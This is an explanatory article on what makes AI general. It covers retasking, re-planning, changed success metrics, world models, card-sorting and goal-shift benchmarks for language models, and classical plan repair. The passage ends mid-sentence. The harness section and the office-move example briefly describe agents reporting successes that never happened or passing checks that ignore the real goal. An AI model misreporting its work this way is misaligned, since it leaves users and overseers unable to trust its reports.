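# Generality as the mark of human-level AI: switching goals, re-planning and competence across unrelated projects

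## What separates general intelligence from narrow skill?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is competent across roughly the range of goals and situations a human can handle. Narrow AI is competent only at one task or a small family of tasks, even if it does them very well. The difference is generality, meaning the range of goals and situations in which a system is competent, not how good it is at any one of them. Researchers disagree about how much generality AGI requires, and according to *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, there is no agreed test for whether a system has enough. Human-level AI, which many writers use as a synonym for AGI, means AI that matches people across the work or thinking they do.

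The standard example of narrowness is a chess engine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody could readily apply its skill to another problem without substantial reprogramming. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the 2016 version of Stockfish, a champion engine built on much the same lines as Deep Blue. It turns a position into a list of features that people designed, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It adds up the weighted features to get a score, then searches through millions of continuations for the move that leads to the best one. Such programs are hard to apply to other work, such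 as keeping accounts, because every part of them is about chess, including features like king safety that have no counterpart elsewhere.

### The office worker and the five abilities

A manager might give an office worker three projects in one year: move the office to a new building, audit the accounts of a small subsidiary, and launch a newsletter. She has done none of them before, but the manager states each goal in a few sentences and she carries it out. This is *retasking*, giving an existing system a new goal without rebuilding or retraining it.

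In their roadmap towards AGI, Adams and colleagues listed nearly the same condition first among their requirements, that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent. They adapted the list from an earlier one that demanded a fixed structure for all tasks, but they allowed a general system to change its own structure as it develops, even drastically, so long as no programmer steps in to do it. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, failed the condition badly. To move its technology to insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and people would have had to score new data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person for each new sort of task.

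Suppose a worker is asked to move an office. She breaks the goal into smaller tasks that together achieve it, which is called *decomposition*, and then puts them in order. The new internet line takes eight weeks to install, so she orders it first. The movers cannot come until the builders have laid the floor, but staff can start packing before that. In the fifth week, the landlord announces that the building will be ready two weeks late. She rebooks the movers, asks for a short extension on the old lease and leaves the internet order alone. This is *re-planning*, which means changing the remaining steps of a plan because the situation, the resources or the goal has changed, and much of the skill is in seeing which steps can stay as they are.

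The newsletter task keeps its name, but its *metric*, the measure by which success is judged, changes. At first the director wants as many subscribers as possible, so the worker runs a prize draw to attract them. Then the director decides to judge the newsletter by the share of subscribers who open it. The prize draw is now a mistake, because people who signed up for a prize seldom read the newsletter. *Adjusting to a new metric* means noticing which earlier choices have become bad under the new measure.

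The last ability is *carrying competence to an unrelated project*. Knowing about floor plans and removal quotes doesn't help with a ledger, but the habit of checking a figure against a second source does, as does a sense of when to stop guessing and ask someone. This ability is the hardest of the five to define because "unrelated" is a matter of degree. Two board games, which share turns, pieces and a winner, are more closely related than an audit and a newsletter, which share little more than a language and an office.

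A chess engine re-plans after every move by its opponent, and does so better than any person, but only within one set of rules and for one metric. If someone wants it to lose narrowly to a child who is learning the game, a programmer has to change what it aims for. An ability shown in one domain is therefore weak evidence of generality. Stronger evidence has to come from watching the same system pursue several goals that its builders did not prepare it for.

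### Breadth is separate from level

The worker will probably not audit as well as a professional auditor. Her claim to generality rests on the breadth of what she can do, and a system can have breadth without high performance, or high performance without breadth. Musser's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. Some scoring schemes, such as the Levels of AGI grid, therefore put breadth and performance on separate axes.

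The phrase "human-level" can refer to breadth or to skill at particular tasks, which obscures the difference between them. A system may fall short of it by doing too few things or by doing many things badly, and these failures have different remedies. Breadth also has no natural maximum. Goertzel argues in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, because every system solves some kinds of problem better than others, though some systems are more general than others. Humans are the usual reference point because they are the most general example we have. A calculator is better than humans at long division, but this doesn't show how broad its abilities are.

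### A general method can produce narrow systems

A second confusion is to mistake a general method of making systems for a general system. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, shows the difference. It consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these to choose which continuations to explore. Training starts with random settings and no knowledge except the rules. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network so that its estimates match the actual results more closely and its move probabilities shift towards the moves the search ranked highest.

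Using thousands of specialised chips to generate games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. At shogi, or Japanese chess, it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours. At Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program, used for comparison. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained players lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

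AlphaZero's training method used essentially the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, adds that the network's input and output layers were hand-crafted and differed from game to game, and that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The method was therefore more general than the players it produced. Similarly, a vocational school might train removals managers, auditors and editors, but if each graduate could do only one of these jobs, an employer with a project of each kind would need three graduates.

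The method's generality still has some value. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, treats generality as a matter of degree and places the algorithms behind AlphaGo well above Deep Blue, which could not play checkers. That seems fair, but an office move lacks two things AlphaZero's method needs: exact rules, so that the program can play enormous numbers of practice games, and a final result that counts as a win, a loss or a draw.

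Developers train a large language model on one task, predicting text, and users can then give it very different jobs by describing them in plain words, without changing the network. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that text prediction is a special task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world, so the range of things people can ask of the model is open-ended. But accepting many kinds of request doesn't show that a model can do the work well over weeks and across projects, and a definition of general intelligence can't settle that either.

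### Doing a task and being able to learn it

Drexler (2018) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that learning and competence are separable parts of intelligence. He notes that people call a child intelligent for being able to learn, but an expert intelligent for being able to perform. An expert who lost the capacity to learn could, in principle, keep their expertise. Machine learning developers routinely separate the two by training a system before people use it.

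A list of the tasks a system can do now is ambiguous evidence of generality. An essay from If Anyone Builds It gives the example of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on those routes, but only Beth can plan a way to an address neither has visited. The essay recommends judging generality by how much a system learns rather than by how much it knows.

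That advice applies particularly to language models because they are trained on so much text. IEEE records a recurring argument that their breadth comes from this exposure and not from a capacity to combine known pieces in new ways. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher also quoted by Musser, thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and learn better. The objection weakens any inference from a long list of successes to an ability to learn, but it matters less to someone who only wants the work done. An employer may not care whether an auditor worked out a method last week or memorised it years ago, at least until a set of accounts fits no known pattern, and such cases are likely to arise over a year of unrelated projects.

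### How the term AGI arose

AI researchers have wanted generality for about as long as the field has existed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, lectured on it in 1971 but was so dissatisfied with the result that he never published it. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that AI programs' lack of generality had been obvious even in 1958. The first symptom he named was that a small addition to the idea of a program often forced a complete rewrite, starting with the data structures. Another was that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use.

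One attempt at generality was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and colleagues proposed in 1957. By McCarthy's account, it was the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the subject matter. It treated solving a problem as transforming one expression into another by permitted rules. McCarthy thought it failed as a general solver because most problems do not take that form and most of the knowledge people need to solve them does not fit into such rules. In 1986 he considered the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". By then much of the field was moving towards systems for specific tasks, where success was easier.

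The term "artificial general intelligence" appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not need to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

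The term spread only after about 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a better title than "Real AI". By Goertzel's account, he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The existing term "strong AI" was a poor alternative because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built something as strong as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book came out in the mid-2000s, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years after the title was chosen.

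At first, researchers outside the mainstream rallied around the term AGI. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and business leaders across the industry later adopted the term. Its meaning became looser as more people used it. Musser finds that many people now use it to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness, and by September 2026 OpenAI was saying that AGI might already have arrived.

Definitions from before that drift already differed. Gubrud's concerns the jobs a system can fill. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field whom Adams and colleagues quote, also started from paid human work, but in 2005 he called for educable systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. A machine already trained for every job would meet Gubrud's definition but not quite meet Nilsson's.

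### Agents and harnesses

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and reacts to their results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and use the feedback to adapt. Agents need not be general. A driverless car is an agent, but it cannot audit accounts. The office worker's projects do require an agent, though, because a task such as moving an office takes a series of actions, not just a single answer.

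A language model by itself receives text and returns text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that a model becomes an agent only when developers surround it with software that provides, at a minimum, memory to carry information from one call to the next and tools to act with. This software, called the *harness*, passes the goal to the model, carries out the action the model proposes, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle. The formula "agent = model + harness" became popular in early 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents.

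Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, offers a stricter definition with four necessary parts: the loop, the tools, a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's limited working context, and a check or limit that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without such a check, nothing stops an agent from reporting a success that never happened. Macedo also warns that "harness" can refer to an evaluation harness, which is software that gives a system standard tasks and grades the results, whereas an agent harness operates while the work is being done.

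The harness complicates any test of generality. Changing the harness can change what an agent can do even when the model stays the same, so a test score measures the two together. It also matters who prepared the harness and when. If engineers write new tools and instructions for the office move, then for the audit, then for the newsletter, they have done part of what the worker did for herself. The agent's success on all three projects is then weaker evidence that anyone can retask it.

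## What does it take to switch to a new goal or a new measure of success?

Whether a system can switch to a new goal depends largely on how it stores the old one. A robot in a corridor can illustrate this. The corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the robot starts in cell 3 and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches cell 5.

The builders can train the robot by trial and error. The robot keeps an estimate of the reward to come for each cell and direction, and adjusts the estimates after every attempt. Each extra step needed to reach the reward reduces its value by a tenth. After enough attempts, the estimate for stepping right from cell 3 is 0.9 and the estimate for stepping left is 0.73, so the robot goes right. Stepping right also has the higher estimate in the other cells. The builders can then discard the estimates and keep a table that lists "right" for each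 cell. A rule like this, which turns a situation into an action, is a *policy*.

Now the reward moves to cell 1, but the robot still walks to cell 5. Nobody can fix this by editing the reward's location in the table, because the table doesn't store it. The location only shaped the answers during training. If the robot had kept its estimates and gone on learning, it would eventually recover, but only by walking to cell 5 repeatedly and lowering its old estimates each time it found nothing there.

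A second robot stores a list of what each step does (for example, right from cell 3 leads to cell 4) separately from the number of the goal cell. Before moving, it counts how many steps each cell is from the goal, so cell 4 is one step away and cell 3 is two. It then takes whichever step lowers the count. When someone changes the goal cell from 5 to 1, the robot counts again and goes left on its first attempt. The list stays the same because the corridor has not changed. Such a list is a simple *world model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly describes the traditional use of these models as predicting the consequences of actions in order to plan, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

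Some systems are hard to switch to a new goal because their builders, or their training, combined knowledge of the world with the goal in one set of stored responses.

### The same contrast in animals

Psychologists can test which kind of control lies behind an animal's behaviour. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the standard experiment, in which rodents learn to press a lever for food, some with moderate training and some with extensive training. The experimenters then put half of them off the food, either by letting them eat their fill or by making them associate it with something unpleasant. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food. Finally, all the animals get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything, which stops them from learning during the test that the lever leads to something they dislike.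 If those put off the food press less, they must be combining what they know about the lever with how they now feel about the food.

Adams (not the Adams of the AGI roadmap) found that when food is paired with poison, moderately trained animals press a lever for it less, but extensively trained animals carry on pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes this experiment in terms of rewards: pressing the lever and then going to the food tray earns 1 before the food is paired with poison and −1 afterwards. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* calls behaviour that adjusts to such a change goal-directed and behaviour that doesn't a habit, and found goal-directed behaviour in mice after limited training.

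The amount of practice only partly explains whether an action becomes a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed the lever less after free access to alcohol, although individual animals varied. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that habits formed rapidly when the appearance of the lever signalled the start of each trial. The animal experiments establish that the same animal can act either out of habit or in pursuit of a goal, so a system that adapts to a new goal in one task may still act out of habit in another.

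### Ways to make the goal an input

The second robot is a tiny *planner*. Larger planners take descriptions of the present situation and the goal, along with a list of actions with their conditions and effects, and search for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Users can replace the goal and leave the rest alone, as long as they can express the new goal in the planner's vocabulary. If that vocabulary covers only crates and vans, users cannot set an audit as the goal until someone writes down the actions that auditing involves.

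A *goal-conditioned policy* takes both the situation and the goal as inputs. In the corridor, it would be a table with a row for each cell and a column for each possible goal, giving 25 entries instead of five. To send the robot to cell 1, the user selects column 1, and the robot recomputes nothing. In practice, a neural network replaces the table, and its developers train it on many goals, hoping it will also handle goals it was not trained on. The approach has a weakness even in the table, which has no column for "visit cell 1 and then return to cell 5".

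Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked how much a competent goal-conditioned policy must have learned about its surroundings. Each goal is a state to reach, either at the next step or eventually, and goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The paper describes an agent by two numbers. The depth *n* is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to that depth at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

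They proved that such an agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the workings of its environment. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reconstruction is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an action works half the time, and an agent can handle goals of up to 51 sub-goals but succeeds only half as often as it could, the estimate of the action's success probability is off by at most 0.14. In the proof, this estimate comes from giving the agent a series of either-or goals and inferring from each choice which alternative is more likely to succeed.

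A system that is competent at enough multi-step goals must therefore contain the second robot's list of steps in some form, whether or not anyone designed it in. The exception is an agent that deals only with the immediate result of its next action, since no such model can be recovered from it. The theorem covers only a finite world whose rules stay fixed and which the agent sees in full, so it does not apply to an office. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of a full view and allows agents that choose partly at random, though it recovers a less accurate model from those. Neither result proves that an agent uses the information to plan.

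Plain-language instructions remove the planner's limit on vocabulary, since a user can describe an office move or an audit to a large language model in the same form. The drawback is that the goal appears in the same text as the background, earlier goals, suggestions the user rejected and the model's own unfinished work. A user who changes the goal adds a sentence to this text without removing the old goal, so the model has to work out which sentences still apply.

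### Goal-completeness

One possible definition of general intelligence is the ability to accept any goal. Liron (2023), in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called an AI goal-complete if it can take an arbitrary goal as input and its actions effectively steer the future towards that goal. Liron compared such an AI to a universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can. In the 1970s a video game such as Breakout had its own circuit board. Manufacturers later switched to general processors that run whatever software they receive, so an electric toothbrush now has roughly the same architecture as the guidance computer of the Apollo moon lander. Liron expected AI to converge on goal-complete systems in the same way, and in 2023 regarded GPT-4 as the furthest step yet in that direction.

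In the discussion of the post, one commenter objected to the word "arbitrary", citing the No Free Lunch theorem. By this theorem, no search method beats blind search when averaged over every function one could try to maximise. Most conceivable goals are noise, such as a list of exact positions for every atom in the universe, and a person does no better at those than random actions would. Someone replied that the theorem is irrelevant in a world as orderly as ours. The objector answered, correctly, that the average is over goals, not worlds, and that physics doesn't restrict which goals people can write down. Still, this rules out only a system that is good at every conceivable goal, which nobody needs. Liron argued in defence that universal computers have the same problem, because most possible programs print unimaginably long strings of near-random digits, and every real computer is very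 bad at this.

The objector's other point is more serious. An agent that acts at random forever will eventually reach the goal state, whatever the goal, so it too seems goal-complete. Only the word "effectively" in the definition rules it out. Liron granted that this was a degenerate case and instead made an empirical claim, that humans (and probably AI within a few years) form one cluster with considerable power over a broad range of goals, while other animals and narrow AI form another. But this makes goal-completeness a matter of degree, unlike a computation, which has a single correct output. Richens and colleagues' definition is better here because it specifies both the set of goals and the permitted failure rate, without which the term "goal-complete" conveys very little about a system.

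A computer engineer in the thread doubted the forecast instead. The engineer argued that manufacturers put general processors into microwave ovens because processors are reliable even when they do more than the job requires. AI lacks that reliability, the engineer said, so engineers would cut a general model down to a narrow one wherever it controlled something important. Liron replied that a goal-complete system would eventually outperform the narrow ones. They disagree about which products companies will build, and the definition could hold either way.

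### When only the measure of success changes

Suppose the office worker has planned the move to finish as quickly as possible, and her manager now wants it to be as cheap as possible. An express firm would move everything in one day for 6,000 dollars. An ordinary firm would take three days and charge 2,500, and the staff could do it themselves in six days with a hired van for 900. She can keep all these facts and the order of many tasks, since the builders still have to lay the floor before anyone carries in a desk. She has to recompute the ranking of the options, which is now reversed, and every choice that depended on the old ranking, such as booking the goods lift for a single day.

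Even in this small case, she may lack information that she didn't need under the old measure, such as the price of parking when only speed counted. She may also have already acted. If she has made a nonrefundable payment of 5,500 dollars to the express firm, she has only 500 left to pay, so the most expensive option is now the cheapest. The central point of *Revisable by Design* (2026) is that when users change a goal while an agent is working, the main constraint is which actions the agent can reverse. The paper distinguishes such goal changes from plan repair, where the surroundings change and the goal stays the same.

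A system can accept a new measure of success and still pursue the old one. Suppose it is planning an office move that must now be done cheaply rather than quickly. It may keep a rule that used to work well, such as always booking the quickest supplier. It may compare the removal firms again but leave in place the expensive fast installation it had chosen for the internet line. Or it may check its work with a test that ignores cost, and report success because the desks have arrived.

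*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests both whether agents complete a task and whether they do so at the lowest cost. The agents planned parts of a trip with software tools. Each basic tool had a random price between 15 and 25, and bundles of tools cost slightly more or less than their parts, so many routes led to the same answer at different prices. The agents were told to reach the answer at the lowest total cost. On five-step tasks, GPT-4o found the right answer 90% of the time but followed the cheapest route only 14% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 94% and 60%. GPT-5 followed the cheapest route 96% of the time, but this fell below 75% on the hardest tasks and to about 35% when prices changed partway through. An evaluator who checked only whether tasks were completed would have missed most of the failures. Because the goal was always to minimize cost, the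 experiment tests the recomputation that a switch from speed to cost would require, but not the switch itself.

### Changes that nobody announces

The second robot recomputed its route because someone told it that the reward had moved. Without that message, it too would have gone right at least once. Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s to study how people respond to an unannounced change. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and is told only whether each match was correct. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes.

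In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 64 rounds of the test to five language models and 120 people, most of them around 18 years old. The rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made significantly more correct matches than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people. The instructions made the test easier by listing the three possible rules and stating that the rule would change periodically, though not when.

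Except for DeepSeek-R1, the models made mostly *perseverative* errors (applying an old rule after it had changed), while people made more errors of other kinds. A high share of perseverative errors doesn't necessarily mean that a player is rigid. Even a perfect player will usually apply the old rule once when the rule changes without notice, so a player who makes almost no other mistakes will also have a high share of these errors.

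Newer models have mostly kept up this performance in text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared ten of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 11 people. The best models matched or beat the people when given written descriptions of the cards, but models did worse when given pictures. With pictures, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either drifting away from it or going back to a rule that the feedback had excluded.

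An agent at work rarely has a list of three rules and a warning, and Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, designed a version of the test without them. Four models, each in the same harness, handled scheduling requests over 90 turns. They had three groups of tools, A, B and C, that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and calls to the others returned a bare failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns, and then group B did. After turn 40, Ye split each run into three copies. B kept working in the first, A worked again in the second, and in the third the agent had to discover that C now worked for the first time. The first copy is a control, because any trouble that also appears there cannot come from the latest change.

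The table shows the share of turns in which the agent completed the task after that split. The last column shows Ye's set-shifting accuracy, first with the normal instructions and then with an added instruction. This accuracy is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change.

| Model | B goes on working | A works again | C works for the first time | Accuracy, normal → added instruction |
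|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.14 → 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.38 → 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.25 → 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks after the switch to C but had one of the lowest accuracy scores. It tended to call several groups at once, even in the control, where nothing had changed, so its low score reflects hedging more than a failure to adapt. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a more serious problem, because in 57% of turns after the switch to C it never called the group that worked.

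The added instruction told the agent to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure, which is also the best strategy in the card test. It greatly improved the results of the two more capable models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but barely affected the other two. This suggests that the more capable models could already switch efficiently but did not do so by default.

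These experiments test whether a system gives up a routine when the feedback turns negative. That matters in any long project, because suppliers and software do fail without notice. But the experiments are much weaker evidence of whether a system can move from an office relocation to an audit. The manager announces the audit, so there is no change to detect. The goal is also new, whereas the card player keeps the same goal of matching cards correctly. The auditor has to break the new goal into parts rather than choose among three known rules, and may wait weeks to learn whether a choice was right. A system could therefore do well at the cards and fail at the audit, while one that is slow to notice an unannounced failure might still carry out a clearly stated new project well.

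### Old goals left in the conversation

When the user does announce a change, earlier content in the conversation usually causes the trouble. *LLM Task Interference* (2024), an early study of the effect, filled the conversation with examples of one task, asked the model to do another, and compared the results with those from an empty history. Some switches lowered performance, but which ones varied by model, and larger models were affected too.

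Noticing the new goal is the easier part of switching. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers who openly moved from one request to another, such as from reviewing their transactions to disputing a charge. To count as recovering from a shift, an agent only had to acknowledge the new goal and not pass the customer to a human. On a set of new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. When Gemini failed, it was often because it carried on with the earlier plan for several turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered less often than GPT-4o, at 79.2%, but scored higher on doing the tasks, with 70% against 60%.

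*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models on conversations that ended in a problem with a known answer. Before reaching that problem, the user twice added a detail, twice revised one and twice switched tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of a set of school mathematics problems when each was given in a single message, but 80.5% at the end of such conversations. On software repairs, GPT-5.5 fell only from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%, while GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero because it used up its allowed actions, mostly on searching through files. The switches were between related tasks, such as finding a restaurant and then booking it, so these figures don't measure how well a model moves to an unrelated project.

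Some of these losses have nothing to do with changing goals. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, separated the causes by running eight models on several versions of the same 414 tasks. The models solved 91.7% when one message contained everything, and 55.4% when the user gave the same information bit by bit. If the user also changed one requirement, the figure fell to 49.9%. It fell further, to 47.4%, if the user suggested a change and then rejected it, even though this left the task as it had been. In one example, a customer buying four bags considers buying two instead but decides against it, so the price should still be for four. The new errors often contained the rejected or outdated detail. The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell by less than one percentage point in each of the four kinds of task after an accepted change, but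 by about seven in both coding and database queries after a rejected one.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that changing requirements lowered scores much more than conversation length did. When the user stated the final goal at the start and only confirmed it in later turns, the average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. When the user added, withdrew and replaced requirements over the same number of turns, it was 0.469.

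The next experiment gave the language model something like the second robot's separate goal slot. A tracker listed the requirements still in force, and when the user dropped one, it also deleted any conclusions that depended on it. This raised the score of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 0.367 to 0.467 on a set of heavily revised tasks, though the tracker was not clearly better than a plain recap with the same computing budget. With the old conversation still in view, even a perfectly accurate list of the final requirements raised the score only to 0.549, so stating the current goal correctly was not enough. One likely reason is that plans and partial results from the old goal remained in the text and still looked valid.

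An agent that switches goals may also have to deal with the effects of actions it took toward the old one. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted six models during tasks on websites, after their actions had already changed the sites' content. The agents often kept working from outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile the state of the site with the new request. Further updates from the user generally helped, but the gains were uneven.

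## How is a goal turned into a plan, and the plan repaired?

In *classical planning*, a program that has been given a goal searches for steps that lead there from the present situation. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson gave the method its usual form in 1971 with STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot. STRIPS borrowed from the General Problem Solver the idea of working on the differences between the present situation and the goal. It describes both as lists of facts. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false.

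A planner can work backwards from the goal. In the office move, the goal is to have the desks in the new office, and only carrying them in achieves that. Carrying them in requires that the builders have laid the floor and that the desks are in a van outside, so these two preconditions become *subgoals*. The first requires builders. The second requires packing, a van and a drive, each with preconditions of its own. The planner continues until every remaining precondition is already true, then lists the actions in reverse order.

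Achieving one subgoal can block another. Returning the keys to the old office helps to end the lease, but if it happens before the packing, nobody can get in to pack. So the planner has to search over the order of the actions as well as the actions themselves. With 20 actions available at each step, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten steps, so practical planners use rules of thumb to decide which to explore first.

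A *hierarchical task network* planner cuts down this search by using recipes written by people. One recipe might break "move an office" into preparing the new building, transferring the furniture and closing the old building. Another might break "transfer the furniture" into hiring a firm, packing and unloading. The planner keeps expanding tasks until all of them are actions it can carry out. If a recipe fails because no removal firm is free, the planner backs up and tries another, such as hiring a van. A library of recipes for removals has none for an audit, so a general system has to come up with its own.

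### From tasks to a schedule

A plan becomes a schedule when each task has a duration and a start time. Suppose a project has four tasks and a deadline of day 11. Task A takes three days. B takes four days and C takes two, and both can start once A is done. D takes three days and needs the results of B and C. In the table, "3–7" means a task starts three days into the project and ends seven days in.

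| Task | Must wait for | Original schedule | Forecast on day 5 | Repaired schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| B | A | 3–7 | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| C | A | 3–5 | 3–10 | replacement, 5–8 |
| D | B and C | 7–10 | 10–13 | 8–11 |

The chain A, B, D takes ten days and the chain A, C, D takes eight. The longest chain, or *critical path*, sets the length of the project, so the original schedule ends on day 10. C has two days of *slack*, meaning it could finish two days late without delaying anything.

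On day 5, when C should have been finished, it turns out to need seven days in all. It would end on day 10, and D could not end before day 13. The critical path now runs through C, so speeding up B would not help. Working back from the deadline shows that D has to start by day 8, so any substitute for C that takes three days or less will do. A three-day alternative exists, and if it starts at once, D runs from day 8 to day 11.

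If the problem had been noticed a day later, the same substitute would have missed the deadline. The repaired schedule is also more fragile than the original, because any delay to the substitute or to D would now mean missing the deadline.

### Repair, a fresh plan or a different goal

Replacing C is *plan repair*, which changes the broken part and leaves B and D unchanged. *Planning afresh* would start from the situation on day 5, with A finished and B half done, and search for any route to the goal. It might find a better one, such as buying a finished product that replaces both B and C, but it might also cancel work that other people are counting on. If no substitute for C takes three days or less and no other route exists, the remaining option is *renegotiating the goal*, for example by asking for a deadline of day 13 or offering a smaller result on day 11.

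Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, recounts earlier research on whether to repair a plan or make a new one. Nebel and Koehler proved that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan takes no less computation than planning from scratch. Fox and colleagues later found that, in a set of delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while planning from scratch changed 66.0%.

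Tewari's own contribution is a rule for choosing. A fresh plan gives the best result still available. A repaired plan may be worse by some amount Δ, but it usually changes fewer actions, and every change may cost something to people who relied on the old plan. Write σ for that cost per change, *D* for the number of changes and *c* for the cost of working out the new plan, with subscripts *R* for repair and *P* for planning afresh. Repair is then the better choice when

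$$\sigma\,(D_P - D_R) > \Delta + c_R - c_P$$

Suppose a repaired plan costs 500 dollars more to carry out than a fresh one, working out either plan is free, and repair changes one booking while the fresh plan changes six. Repair is the better choice if σ, the cost to other people of each changed booking, is more than 100 dollars. If nobody minds the changes, σ is zero and the fresh plan is better. Tewari concludes that as language models make planning nearly free, the only remaining reason to keep a broken plan is that others depend on it.

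Deep damage favours a new plan over a repair, because the repair then takes more work and gives a worse result. The damage is deeper when more tasks depend on the one that failed, since the failure puts them in doubt too. For a plan of *n* tasks in which *R* pairs are linked by dependency, directly or through other tasks, one randomly chosen failure affects 1 + *R*/*n* tasks on average. The four-task project has five such pairs, so the average is 2.25. It would be 2.5 if the tasks formed a single chain and 1 if they were independent. The agent should stop when asking a human or giving up is worth more than any repair or new plan.

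The derivation holds within the model, and Tewari's numerical checks found no exceptions to it. But someone has to supply σ and the value of success, and an agent that misjudges how far the damage reaches will misapply a correct rule.

### How language-model agents plan

Language-model agents seldom contain a classical planner. The model writes the plan itself, usually as a list of tasks in ordinary language, and the harness keeps the list in the text the model sees at each step. The model picks a task and calls a tool, for example to run a search or edit a file. Depending on the result, it then ticks the task off or changes the list. Many harnesses also have the model run checks, such as a program's tests, and many have it save notes to a file because a long job produces more text than it can take in at once. Some let the model delegate a task to a second agent, which starts with a short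 brief and reports back.

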